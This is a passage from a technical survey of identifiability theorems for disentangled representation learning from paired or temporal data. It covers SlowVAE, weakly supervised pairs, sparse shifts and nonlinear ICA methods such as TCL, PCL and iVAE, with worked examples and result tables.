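So no generalized Laplace model with the wrong α can match the image pairs exactly. This helps identifiability but is a problem for SlowVAE, which fixes α at 1. If the true value is about 0.5, SlowVAE cannot reach the exact match that Theorem 1 requires. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but argue that any α below 2 still breaks the rotational symmetry, because such a prior favours representations that line up with the axes.

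Ahuja and colleagues also consider changes whose distribution is unknown. They assume that the factors change independently, with every change drawn from the same non-Gaussian distribution, which has mean zero and allows no change larger than some δ. As δ goes to zero, the factors become identifiable up to order, signs and an offset. Small changes help because any smooth h is nearly linear over a short distance, so the problem becomes close to linear ICA.

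**Independent changes.** Heavy tails alone do not identify the axes, as the rest-or-move example showed. A smooth transition density proportional to exp(−λ‖Δ‖), where ‖Δ‖ is the ordinary length, also has heavier tails than a Gaussian but is the same in every direction. For this density, the proof shows only that h preserves length, which every rotation does. With independent generalized Laplace changes, the exponent is a sum over the factors, and this sum differs between (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71).

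The factors can be identified even when their changes are not independent. For example, a density proportional to exp(−λ max|Δᵢ|) makes the changes dependent, but its contours are squares, and the only linear maps that preserve these squares are signed permutations.

Both models in Theorem 1 have d factors, so J is a square matrix and has a determinant. If the learned model had more factors than the true one, h could not be both continuous and injective, because a continuous map from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one must send some different points to the same point. A generator whose output didn't depend on the extra coordinates could still match all the images, but it would not be injective. Klindt and colleagues note that, in practice, the learned model usually has more dimensions than the true one, a case the theorem does not cover.

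The proof requires the generator to be injective, meaning that different factor values always give different images. If two sets of values give the same image, no encoder can tell from the image which set produced it. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, and an object hidden behind another could be anywhere behind it. Even the sprite example breaks this condition if the positions are Gaussian and the picture has edges, since every position outside the picture gives the same black image. Klindt and colleagues mention that the true generator may have no inverse when objects occlude each other.

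The proof compares densities point by point, so it applies only to models that reproduce the distribution of pairs exactly. An exact match would require unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and perfect training. Theorem 1 does not bound the error in the factors when the match is only close. Klindt and colleagues list imperfect optimisation and finite data among the practical departures from their theory, and they regard the effects of such departures as an important open question.

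### Whether the changes have to be sparse

Klindt and colleagues describe the condition α < 2 as critical, because it ensures that the transitions are sparse. In their proof, they need the condition to compare the two sums in each column of J, but another proof of that step works for every α except 2. Since h is linear and preserves length, the squares of the entries in each column of J must add up to 1. The α-th powers of their absolute values must also add up to 1. For a number strictly between 0 and 1, the α-th power is larger than the square if α < 2 and smaller if α > 2. Either way, the two sums can be equal only if every entry is 0, 1 or −1. This argument avoids Hadamard's inequality and gives the same signed permutations when α > 2, where the changes have lighter tails than a Gaussian.

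Ahuja and colleagues state their version of the theorem for all α ≠ 2 and point out that this generalizes Theorem 1. They treat the transition as a random mechanism that turns the first frame's factors into the second's. If the mechanism is known, the factors are identifiable up to its *equivariances*, the smooth invertible maps that have the same effect whether applied before or after the random step. Rotating the sprite's coordinates and then adding a Gaussian step gives the same distribution as adding the step and then rotating. With a Laplace step, the order matters, so rotation is not an equivariance and cannot cause ambiguity.

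A third result concerns *contrastive learning*, in which an encoder learns to recognise which images belong together as a pair. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, assume that the factors of the first image, z₀, are uniformly distributed over a convex body, such as a box. Given z₀, the density of z₁ is proportional to exp(−δ(z₀, z₁)) inside that body, where δ is a distance. The encoder recovers the factors up to an affine map whenever δ comes from a norm, including the ordinary length (Theorem 5). If δ is S^(1/α) or S, up to a constant factor, with α at least 1 and not equal to 2, the encoder recovers them up to a permutation, sign flips and rescaling (Theorem 6).

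The proof follows the same outline as that of Theorem 1. As the number of unrelated images in the training task goes to infinity, an encoder that minimises the training loss matches the true transition distribution exactly. Setting the two images equal shows that the normalising constants agree, so the map between true and learned factors preserves δ. A 1972 theorem by Mankiewicz, which extends the Mazur–Ulam result to convex bodies, then implies that the map is affine. Finally, Li and So proved in 1994 that the only matrices that preserve S^(1/α), when α ≥ 1 and α ≠ 2, are signed permutations.

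Theorem 6 covers α = 3 but not the values below 1 found in video, because S^(1/α) is not a norm for those values. Theorem 1 covers those values but not α = 3. Both theorems use an exact match and a transition density that is not the same in every direction. Sparse independent changes are one way to get such a density.

Even Gaussian changes can identify the factors if another part of the model breaks the symmetry. In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) studied Gaussian-type changes on a sphere, with a separate rate for each factor. They proved that the encoder recovers the factors up to rotations within groups that share a rate. If all the rates differ, each group contains only one factor, so no rotation remains.

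The sprite gives a similar example in two dimensions. Suppose its horizontal and vertical positions have the same spread, and their changes are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. After a 45-degree rotation, the changes in the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.92, so a model with independent changes cannot match them in the rotated axes.

The shape of the factor space can also break the symmetry. In simulations with ten factors distributed uniformly in a box and Gaussian changes, Zimmermann and colleagues reached an MCC of 99.8% when they also confined the encoder's output to a box. Without that restriction, the MCC was 58.3%. They suggest that the encoder can locate the axes from the sides of the box.

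### Why sparsity still matters for an imperfect model

Sparsity is unnecessary when the model's α exactly matches the true one, but a model with the wrong α can only approximate the true distribution, and sparsity can then determine whether the best approximation has the right axes. Suppose a model assumes Laplace changes, as SlowVAE does, and the only choice is between the true axes and axes rotated by 45 degrees. The log density of a transition is a constant minus λ(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|), so the model fits better with the axes that give a smaller average of |Δ₁| + |Δ₂|. The table gives this average for independent changes with a variance of 1. These calculations do not come from any of the papers.

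| Distribution of the true changes | Average in the true axes | Average in the rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Laplace, α = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Laplace, α = 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Gaussian, α = 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Uniform | 1.73 | 1.63 |

A Laplace model fits better with the true axes than with the rotated axes if the real changes are Laplace, and the difference is larger if α is 0.5. If the changes are uniform, the limit of the generalized Laplace family as α goes to infinity, the model fits better with the rotated axes and would learn entangled factors. SlowVAE's α is therefore wrong in a harmless direction for video, as long as the changes are close to independent.

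If the changes are only slightly non-Gaussian, for example with α = 1.9, the factors are still identifiable by Theorem 1, but rotating the move (1, 0) by 45 degrees increases S by only 3.5%. The true and rotated models would assign almost the same probability to each pair of frames, so telling them apart would take a great many pairs.

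## Proofs for pairs in which only some factors change

With heavy-tailed transitions, a model with the wrong axes assigns the wrong probability to each change, but detecting the error can take many pairs. If some factors stay exactly fixed between the two images, one pair can be enough. The sprite's move from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.84, 0.50) did not change its vertical position, but it changed both entangled factors, to (0.76, 0.76). A model that uses the entangled factors and allows only one of them to change per pair assigns this move zero probability.

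This argument depends on which factors change, not on how much they change, so the changes need not follow a particular distribution. However, the other factors must stay exactly the same, so proofs of this kind do not cover the sparse transitions of Klindt and colleagues.

### Pairs with a known number of changes

In 2020, Locatello and colleagues proposed a model that generates a pair of images in three steps.

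1. Draw d independent factors from the same continuous distribution and generate the first image from them.
2. Pick a random set S of d − k factors for the two images to share.
3. Keep the factors in S, redraw the other k from the original distribution, and generate the second image.

The learner observes neither the factors nor S but is given k, which is the same for every pair. The generator must be smooth and have a smooth inverse. For every factor i, two independent draws of S must also have a nonzero probability of sharing only i. If a model of this form reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly, then by the theorem each of its learned coordinates is an invertible function of a single factor, and each factor has its own coordinate.

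This result is weaker than a signed permutation because the function can be curved. A learned coordinate might depend only on the sprite's horizontal position but change quickly near the edges of the picture and slowly in the middle, which would lower the MCC.

The main argument of the proof considers all the pairs that share a particular set S of factors. In these pairs, the learned model must also keep a set T of d − k coordinates fixed. These coordinates stay the same however the factors outside S change, so they depend only on the factors in S. Another shared set S′ has its own T′, and a coordinate in both T and T′ can depend only on factors in both S and S′. If S and S′ share only one factor, the coordinate depends on that factor alone. The argument relies little on the factors being independent, as long as every combination of factor values can occur.

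As stated, the condition on S excludes the sparsest changes. If k of the d factors change in each pair, any two sets of shared factors have at least d − 2k members in common, so they can overlap in a single factor only if k is at least (d − 1)/2. With five factors and one change per pair, any two shared sets have three or more factors in common. But the proof also works with more than two sets. The shared sets {1,2,3,4}, {1,2,3,5}, {1,2,4,5} and {1,3,4,5} have only factor 1 in common. It is enough that, for any two factors, the first changes and the second stays the same in some pairs of images, and the reverse happens in others.

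### How Ada-GVAE chooses the shared coordinates

Real pairs seldom come with a known k. Ada-GVAE, the learning method that Locatello and colleagues based on this model, estimates from each pair which coordinates the images share. It is a variational autoencoder, so its encoder turns each image into a normal distribution for every coordinate. Let δᵢ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two images' distributions for coordinate i. The method treats the coordinate as shared if δᵢ is below

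τ = ½(maxᵢ δᵢ + minᵢ δᵢ),

which is halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence. For a shared coordinate, it replaces the two distributions with one normal distribution that has their average mean and average variance. The decoder then has to reconstruct both images from the same information about that coordinate. Hosoya had introduced this averaging in 2019, in a method that needed to know which factors the images shared.

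Locatello and colleagues remark that the threshold always gives the right number of changes if the encoder is disentangled. This is true when only one factor changes, but not in general. Suppose three factors change by 4, 2 and 0, and a disentangled encoder has a standard deviation of 0.1 for each. The divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance σ² is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ², so the three divergences are 800, 200 and 0, and the threshold is 400. The method treats the second factor as shared, so the decoder gets a value that is wrong by one unit for both images. More generally, if the standard deviations are equal and at least one factor is fixed, any change smaller than 71% of the largest one counts as no change.

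The same rule lets the method ignore small drifts, so it can work with pairs that break the theorem's assumption of exactly fixed factors. On benchmarks, it did better when fewer factors changed.

### What matched pairs guarantee

Sometimes a researcher knows which factors two images share, as with photographs of different people wearing the same glasses. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what such pairs guarantee. They split disentanglement into two properties:

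- *Consistency* means that a coordinate responds only to its factor.
- *Restrictiveness* means that a factor affects only its coordinate.

An encoder that maps the sprite to (z₁, z₁ + z₂) has only one of these properties for each factor. The first coordinate is consistent because it responds only to horizontal position, but horizontal position is not restricted to that coordinate because it also affects the second. Vertical position is restricted to the second coordinate, but that coordinate is not consistent because it also responds to horizontal position.

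Pairs that share a known set of factors guarantee consistency for that set. Suppose the two images in every real pair have the same horizontal position, and a learned generator produces pairs with the same first coordinate. If the generated pairs have the same distribution as the real ones, they must also share horizontal position, so horizontal position cannot change while the first coordinate is fixed. By the same argument in reverse, the learned encoder's first coordinate cannot change while horizontal position is fixed.

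Such pairs do not guarantee restrictiveness. In a counterexample by Shu and colleagues, one factor is an angle and the other two are the coordinates of a point drawn uniformly from a disc. The learned generator rotates the point by the angle. Rotation does not change the uniform distribution, so pairs that share the angle still have exactly the right distribution, but changing the learned angle also moves the point.

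The counterexample also works with three independent standard normals, using the first as the angle. This version fits the model of Locatello and colleagues with a single shared set. It contradicts the step in their published proof where they conclude that a single shared set separates the shared factors from the changed ones in both directions. Their theorem still holds, because the argument about overlapping sets needs only consistency.

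Guaranteeing restrictiveness for a factor requires pairs in which only that factor changes. Consistency for a set of factors is equivalent to restrictiveness for all the others. Shu and colleagues also proved that both properties carry over to unions and intersections. For example, consistency for {1,2} and for {2,3} implies consistency for {1,2,3} and for {2}. If every factor is consistent, every factor is also restricted, and the encoding is fully disentangled. So it is enough to have, for each factor, one collection of pairs that share that factor.

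Neither the assumptions of Locatello and colleagues nor those of Shu and colleagues include the other set. Locatello and colleagues describe theirs as strictly weaker because they need only the number of changed factors, but their theorem also assumes that the factors are independent, which Shu and colleagues' results on matched pairs do not.

Dependent factors can still prevent identification if some combinations of values never occur. Suppose sprites of various colours appear only in the lower-left and upper-right quarters of the picture. A sprite moving along one axis at a time cannot get from one quarter to the other without entering an empty quarter. A learned colour coordinate could therefore encode colour differently in each quarter and still never change when a sprite moves horizontally or vertically. Shu and colleagues assume that there are no such gaps.

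Shu and colleagues tested the theory on Shapes3D, a set of images of simple three-dimensional objects, by training 864 models to guarantee either consistency or restrictiveness for one factor. Six of the experimental settings used the intersection rule, and the results agreed with it in all but one, where training had failed to match the distribution of the data. Consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across the models, although neither implies the other. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the models' inductive bias, and suspect that the correlation has led others to believe that sharing a factor is enough to disentangle it.

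### The same shifts in every scene

These results ignore the sizes of the changes. In *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022) use these sizes by assuming that every scene undergoes the same changes. They have in mind an agent that acts on its surroundings, such as a player whose keystroke moves a spacecraft by a fixed distance.

There are m unknown shifts δ₁, …, δₘ. The data pair every scene x = g(z) with the shifted scenes g(z + δ₁), …, g(z + δₘ). The factors z can have any continuous distribution that covers the whole space, so they may depend on one another. The generator g must be injective and analytic (equal to its Taylor series near every point).

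The learner looks for an encoder f and a guess δ′ for each shift such that

f(x′) = f(x) + δ′

for every scene x and its shifted version x′. The guess for a given shift must be the same in all scenes. An encoder that always returns zero would satisfy the equation with guesses of zero. To exclude it, Ahuja and colleagues require the guesses to span the factor space, so that no direction is missing. If the true shifts span it too, and a technical condition holds, the encoder recovers the factors up to an invertible affine map, f(x) = Az + c. For four balls on a flat surface, which have eight coordinates, this takes at least eight shifts.

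The technical condition does more work than it seems to. Write a(z) = f(g(z)) for the map from true to learned factors, so that a(z + δ) = a(z) + δ′. Differentiating gives J(z + δ) = J(z), where J is the Jacobian of a. An affine map has this property, but so does a map with a ripple that repeats at exactly the length of the shift. If the sprite's shifts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the map

a(z) = (z₁ + 0.1 sin 2πz₂, z₂)

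satisfies the equation in every scene, although its first coordinate mixes the two positions.

Ahuja and colleagues exclude such ripples with a regularity condition on the derivatives of a. Given the equation, the condition is equivalent to requiring that the change of J in the direction of the shift be zero on a set of positive volume. For an analytic map, this change must then be zero everywhere, so the condition assumes most of what the result concludes. Shifting each factor by two amounts whose ratio is irrational, such as 1 and √2, would also exclude the ripples, though the paper does not include this remedy. No continuous ripple can repeat at both lengths, so J must be constant and a must be affine.

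### Why one-factor shifts remove the mixing

Once the map is affine, the rest of the proof takes a few lines. Substituting f(x) = Az + c into the equation gives

A(z + δ) + c = Az + c + δ′, and therefore Aδ = δ′.

Suppose a shift changes only factor j, by an amount b, and the learner's guess changes only coordinate m, by an amount s. Then A maps b·eⱼ to s·eₘ, where eⱼ and eₘ are unit vectors, so column j of A has a single nonzero entry, s/b in row m. With one such shift for each factor, every column has a single nonzero entry. These entries are all in different rows because the guesses span the space. The encoder therefore recovers the factors up to their order, scale, sign and an offset.

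For example, suppose the sprite's true shifts are (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the learner's guesses for them are (0, 1) and (3, 0). Then A must map (1, 0) to (0, 0.25) and (0, 1) to (1.5, 0). The first learned coordinate is therefore 1.5z₂ and the second is 0.25z₁, each plus a constant. The learner has swapped the factors and got both scales wrong, but has not mixed them. A 45-degree rotation would turn (4, 0) into (2.83, 2.83), which cannot match a guess that changes only one factor.

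Identifying the factors requires knowing that each shift changes only one of them, but not which one or by how much. If the learner's guessed shifts may change p coordinates at once, it recovers the factors only in blocks of p.

### Shifts that change several factors

Blocks also arise when each shift changes several factors. Suppose the agent moves one ball at a time, changing both of the ball's coordinates. Given information about which shifts act on the same ball, the learner can separate the balls, but the two coordinates of each ball remain linearly mixed. In the general theorem, the shifts act on non-overlapping blocks of p factors, and A consists of an invertible p × p matrix for each block, apart from the order of the coordinates.

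Overlapping blocks can remove the remaining mixing, even if no shift changes a factor on its own. With four factors, for example, the shifts might act on the blocks {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}. The blocks {1,2} and {3,4} cover every factor once, and so do {2,3} and {4,1}, so the theorem for non-overlapping blocks applies to both groupings. The table shows which factor each block of one grouping shares with each block of the other.

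| | {2,3} | {4,1} |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 2 | 1 |
| {3,4} | 3 | 4 |

Consider a learned coordinate ẑ that belongs to {1,2} in one grouping and to {4,1} in the other. It must satisfy both

ẑ = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + a₀ and ẑ = b₁z₁ + b₄z₄ + b₀.

Subtracting gives

(a₁ − b₁)z₁ + a₂z₂ − b₄z₄ + a₀ − b₀ = 0

for every scene. The factors can vary freely, so a₂ and b₄ must be zero, and ẑ depends only on z₁. The same argument isolates the other three factors.

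This takes two shifts per block, or eight in all, compared with four if each shift changes one factor. In general, d overlapping blocks of p consecutive factors need p × d shifts. The learner must also know which shifts act on the same block, but need not know which factors the block contains.

### Simulations with known shifts

Ahuja and colleagues tested these results in 2022 on simulated data with 6, 10 or 20 factors. A randomly chosen invertible neural network generated the 10,000 training scenes from the factors. The factors were either independent and uniform, or normal with dependence within each half of the list. The table gives the MCC in per cent.

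| Factors | Distribution | One-factor shifts, all applied to each scene | One-factor shifts, one per scene | Overlapping two-factor shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | normal | 99 | 99 | 95 |
| 10 | normal | 99 | 99 | 96 |
| 20 | normal | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 6 | uniform | 99 | 99 | 86 |
| 10 | uniform | 99 | 99 | 88 |
| 20 | uniform | 99 | 82 | 81 |

Recovery was almost perfect when every scene underwent every one-factor shift, whether or not the factors were independent. The networks evidently did not learn the kind of ripples the equation permits. With a single random shift per scene, recovery was just as good for 6 and 10 factors but fell to 82–88% for 20. Having less data may explain part of the drop, since each of the 20 shifts occurred in only about 500 scenes instead of 10,000.

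For non-overlapping blocks of two, the researchers used a version of the MCC that ignores mixing inside a block. With all shifts applied to each scene, this score was 99% in five of the six settings and 85% in the sixth, which had 20 uniform factors. With one shift per scene, the score for 20 uniform factors fell to 51%.

They also rendered 64×64-pixel pictures of two, three or four balls and applied one shift to each picture. Moving one ball along one axis gave an MCC of 99.4% with two balls, 98.1% with three and 97.5% with four. Shifts of two factors gave 71–87% with as many blocks as factors, and 86–93% with all possible pairs of factors. The program generated new pictures until training converged, so there was no fixed training set.

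### Sparse shifts between text embeddings

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to pairs of texts and lets the shifts vary in size. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the paper assumes that concepts such as gender or language affect it linearly. An autoencoder then reconstructs the difference between two embeddings from as few concept changes as possible. The paper proves that this method recovers the concepts up to order and scale if, among other conditions, for any two concepts some pairs change the first but not the second, and others do the reverse. The proof also assumes that the sparsity limit equals the true average number of changes, which is unknown in practice. On a data set with two correlated concepts, the method reached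 an MCC of 90%, compared with 50–58% for ordinary sparse autoencoders, which learn from single embeddings. The advantage was much smaller on some real texts, such as 62% against 57–61% for examples of a model refusing requests. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the first paper, found that the method's MCC stayed level as the correlation between two concepts increased. But across the methods tested, changing one learned feature often affected several concepts, so a high MCC does not guarantee that each concept can be controlled separately.

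### How far ordinary video meets these conditions

Ordinary video does not label shifts or shared factors, so the main difference between the theorems is how much each assumes about a pair. The table includes Theorem 1 of Klindt and colleagues for comparison. The result of Shu and colleagues assumes that the learner knows which factor each pair shares, which fixes the order of the factors. The other three results leave the order undetermined.

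| Result | What stays exactly fixed | What the learner knows | Independent factors? | What remains undetermined for each factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locatello and colleagues | d − k factors in each pair | k | yes | an invertible function |
| Shu and colleagues | one factor at a time | which factor | no | an invertible function |
| Ahuja and colleagues, one-factor shifts | all factors but one | that each shift changes one factor, and which scenes undergo the same shift | no | scale, sign and offset |
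| Klindt and colleagues | nothing | α and λ | yes | sign |

Measured positions and sizes in video rarely stay exactly fixed, since even a resting object's mask may change by a few pixels. Heavy-tailed changes are closer to one-factor changes than Gaussian ones are, but still not very close. If two factors change independently with α = 0.5, roughly the value for position in YouTube-VOS, the smaller change is less than a quarter of the larger one in 52% of pairs, compared with 31% for Gaussian changes. Treating the smaller change as zero would therefore discard a substantial change in almost half of these heavy-tailed pairs. Real changes in position and size also tend to coincide, which makes the one-factor approximation even less accurate.

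The shifts are even less likely to be the same in every scene. When a pedestrian comes one metre closer to the camera, their area in the image grows by 23% if they started 10 metres away, but by only 11% if they started 20 metres away. If the factor is distance instead of area, both pedestrians undergo the same shift, so whether the condition holds can depend on how one measures the factors. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that the shifts may differ between scenes but leave that case open. They also consider only the moments just before and after an action. If someone pushes a ball off a table, a camera that takes its second frame too late will record the fall as well as the push.

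Other factors change too rarely. An object usually keeps its colour throughout a clip, so pairs of frames never show colour changing. Unless the factors are independent, an encoder could then measure horizontal position from one zero point for red squares and another for blue ones. This mismatch would not show up in any pair, because both frames show a square of the same colour.

The conditions are more realistic for machines and controlled experiments. Locatello and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that turns some joints between two frames and keeps others still. Physical constants can also be exactly equal in two recordings. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories*, trained a network on pairs of simulated flows with the same viscosity but different starting conditions. The network compressed one flow into a short code and used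 the code to predict the other. A code of one number was enough, and that number rose or fell steadily with viscosity, although the network never received the true viscosities. Chen and colleagues do not prove that this must happen. A variant trained only to predict the next time step gave nearly the same code for every viscosity.

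## Comparison with independent component analysis

Assuming that the factors are independent is not enough to recover them from unordered images, no matter how many there are. ICA researchers kept this assumption and looked for extra information in the order of the samples. They have used time this way for linear mixtures since the early 1990s, and for nonlinear ones since at least 2003.

### Autocorrelation and slow features

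A signal's *autocorrelation* at lag one is its correlation with its own value one step earlier. Suppose the sprite's horizontal and vertical positions, z₁ and z₂, are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and autocorrelations 0.9 and 0.5. If we turn the coordinates by 45 degrees, the new coordinates y₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 are still uncorrelated at any single moment. But the correlation between y₁ now and y₂ one step earlier is (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2, whereas the same correlation between z₁ and z₂ is zero. If both autocorrelations were 0.7, this correlation would be zero for the turned coordinates too, and the turned coordinates would be indistinguishable from the true ones.

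For a linear mixture, the signals' correlations over time can be enough to recover the sources. The first step is to transform the signals so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which leaves only a rotation unknown. The true axes are then the eigenvectors of the matrix of lagged correlations, and they are unique if no two sources have the same autocorrelation. This works even if every source is Gaussian. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) traces the approach back to a 1991 paper by Tong and colleagues.

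*Slow feature analysis*, which Wiskott and Sejnowski introduced in 2002, finds functions of the data that change as little as possible over time. It minimises the average squared change E[(y(t) − y(t−1))²] of a feature y, which must have mean zero and variance 1 and be uncorrelated with the features already found. Without the variance requirement, a constant feature would be optimal. For a feature with variance 1 and autocorrelation ρ, the average squared change is 2(1 − ρ), so the slowest feature is the one with the highest autocorrelation.

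With nonlinear functions, several of the slowest features can be functions of the same factor. If a Gaussian factor has autocorrelation ρ, its square (minus 1) has autocorrelation ρ², and a suitable polynomial of degree k has autocorrelation ρᵏ. For the sprite with autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.5, the six slowest features are all functions of horizontal position, with autocorrelations from 0.90 down to 0.53, and vertical position comes seventh. In 2014, Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott published an extension that recovers the sources one after another, and showed that a method of this kind separates nonlinear mixtures if all the sources have distinct autocorrelation functions. Hyvärinen and colleagues say this is probably the first identifiability proof for nonlinear ICA with general nonlinearities, but they consider its condition unrealistic in many cases. Horizontal and vertical position, for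 example, may well have similar autocorrelations.

Squared change is also the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density, up to constants, so the penalty itself does not favour the true axes over rotated ones. Klindt and colleagues note that almost all earlier methods similar to theirs are variants of slow feature analysis with this squared penalty. In 2003, however, Hashimoto found that a sparse penalty based on the Cauchy distribution gave features more like those of complex cells in the visual cortex. In 2012, Cadieu and Olshausen used the squared penalty but reported that penalising absolute change worked about as well on their task.

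### Time-contrastive learning

In 2016, Hyvärinen and Morioka turned nonlinear ICA into a classification task. Their method, *time-contrastive learning* (TCL), cuts a time series into segments and trains a neural network to predict which segment a single sample came from. The network turns the sample x into features h(x), and a linear classifier predicts the segment from them.

The theory assumes that the factors are independent and that their distributions differ between segments. In segment τ, the log density of factor zᵢ is

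λᵢ(τ)q(zᵢ) − log Z,

where q is the same function throughout, λᵢ(τ) varies from segment to segment, and Z is a normalising constant. With q(z) = −z²/2, each factor is a Gaussian whose variance changes. With q(z) = −|z|, it is a Laplace variable whose spread changes.

Take three segments of equal length in which the sprite's positions are Gaussian with mean zero. Both variances are 1 in the first segment. The horizontal variance is 4 in the second, and the vertical variance is 4 in the third. With unlimited data, the best classifier computes the log of the ratio between the segments' densities. The generator contributes the same Jacobian term to the density in every segment, so this term cancels, which leaves

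log p₂(x) − log p₁(x) = 0.375z₁² − 0.69,
log p₃(x) − log p₁(x) = 0.375z₂² − 0.69.

To classify well, the network has to calculate z₁² and z₂² from the pixels, or two features from which a linear map can recover them. If the two variances always rose and fell together, the sum z₁² + z₂² would be enough, and the network would learn nothing about the axes. The theorem therefore requires the λᵢ(τ) to vary in n linearly independent ways for n factors, which takes at least n + 1 segments.

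TCL recovers the values q(zᵢ) up to an unknown linear mixture. Since these values are independent and non-Gaussian, linear ICA can then separate them. If q is a square or an absolute value, the sign of zᵢ is lost, but Hyvärinen and Morioka showed that it can be recovered in principle. The images with zᵢ = 0 divide the others into two halves, and giving these halves opposite signs determines each factor up to a monotonic function. They warn that this last step may be very difficult to implement.

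*Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) describes manual segmentation as expensive, inaccurate and often impossible. It instead uses a hidden Markov model to infer when the distributions switch.

### Permutation-contrastive learning

TCL relies on distributions that change over time. *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2017) covers the opposite case, in which each factor keeps the same distribution but its successive values depend on each other. Its method, *permutation-contrastive learning* (PCL), trains a network to distinguish real pairs of consecutive samples from pairs in which the second sample comes from a random time. A video version would only have to classify whether two frames were consecutive, whereas a variational autoencoder such as SlowVAE has to model every pixel.

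The best classifier computes the log of the ratio between the density of a real pair and that of a shuffled one. The Jacobian terms cancel again. Because the factors are independent, the result is a sum with one term per factor,

Σᵢ Qᵢ(zᵢ, zᵢ′), where Qᵢ(zᵢ, zᵢ′) = log p(zᵢ′ | zᵢ) − log p(zᵢ′),

and z and z′ are the factors in the earlier and later frames. PCL gives its network the same structure. It computes one set of coordinates for each frame and adds up terms that each compare a single coordinate across the two frames.

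This structure reveals wrong coordinates. Suppose a network uses y₁ and y₂, the true factors rotated by 45 degrees. It can't represent an interaction between y₁ in one frame and y₂ in the other. The strength of that interaction in the best classifier is (d₁ − d₂)/2, where dᵢ is the mixed derivative ∂²Qᵢ/∂zᵢ∂zᵢ′, so the rotated coordinates can give the best classifier only if d₁ = d₂ for every pair of frames. With Gaussian changes of equal variance, d₁ and d₂ are the same constant. With most non-Gaussian changes, they depend on how far each factor moved, so they usually differ when the two factors move by different amounts.

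To exclude all other smooth invertible maps as well as rotations, PCL's theorem has two conditions on each factor:

- *Uniform dependence* means that dᵢ exists, is continuous and is never zero.
- The factor must not be *quasi-Gaussian*, which means that dᵢ must not be, up to sign, a function of zᵢ multiplied by the same function of zᵢ′.

PCL can recover every factor up to an invertible function, unless the factors are Gaussian or similar. In that case, it removes the nonlinear part of the mixing but leaves a linear mixture.

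Later theorems relax these conditions. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) treats the two samples as two views of the same sources, possibly through different generators, and its condition does not necessarily imply uniform dependence. Schell and Oberhauser (2021), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals*, drop the classification task and instead look for an invertible map whose outputs are independent of each other both at the same time and across different times. They prove that this is enough to recover the sources up to order and monotonic scaling. Recovery remains impossible if a source never changes, because it then gives no more information than a single sample, or if the sources are deterministic, because independence is then trivially satisfied.

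### Auxiliary variables

In 2018, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner combined TCL and PCL by introducing an *auxiliary variable* u, which is any observed quantity that affects the distributions of the factors. It can be the time, as in TCL, or the previous sample, as in PCL, but also a class label or a sound recorded with the image. The factors must be independent once u is known. The network learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u comes from another sample.

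u cannot simply be a function of x. Suppose x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and u = x₁. Once u is known, z₁ = u − z₂, so the factors are no longer independent.

The theorem's main condition is called the *Assumption of Variability*. Let qᵢ(zᵢ, u) be the log density of factor i given u. For all n factors together, the first and second derivatives of qᵢ with respect to zᵢ form a vector of 2n numbers. At every point z, there must be 2n + 1 values of u for which subtracting the first vector from each of the others gives 2n linearly independent vectors. If this condition holds and the learned coordinates are smooth and invertible, those coordinates match the factors up to an invertible function of each.

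The proof explains the odd number 2n + 1. Write zᵢ as a function of the learned coordinates y. The classifier has no terms that combine two different coordinates yⱼ and yₖ, so differentiating with respect to both gives

Σᵢ [qᵢ″ · (∂zᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂zᵢ/∂yₖ) + qᵢ′ · ∂²zᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ] = c(y).

At a fixed y, the unknowns are c(y) and the 2n coefficients (products and second derivatives) that multiply qᵢ″ and qᵢ′. Only qᵢ″ and qᵢ′ depend on u, so taking 2n + 1 values of u and subtracting one equation from the others removes c(y). If the values are sufficiently different, the remaining 2n equations are independent and all the coefficients are zero. In particular, (∂zᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂zᵢ/∂yₖ) = 0, so no factor can depend on two learned coordinates.

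Hyvärinen and colleagues hope that, in practice, the network does not have to be constrained to be invertible. In simulations with five factors, they left it unconstrained and still separated the sources about as well as TCL did.

### iVAE

Khemakhem and colleagues brought the auxiliary variable to variational autoencoders in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019). Their *identifiable VAE* (iVAE) has no classification task. Its prior p(z|u) depends on u, and it maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of the images,

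log p(x|u) ≥ E_q[log (p(x|z)p(z|u)/q(z|x,u))].

The prior treats the factors as independent given u and takes each from an *exponential family*:

log p(zᵢ|u) = log mᵢ(zᵢ) + Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ)λᵢⱼ(u) − log Zᵢ(u),

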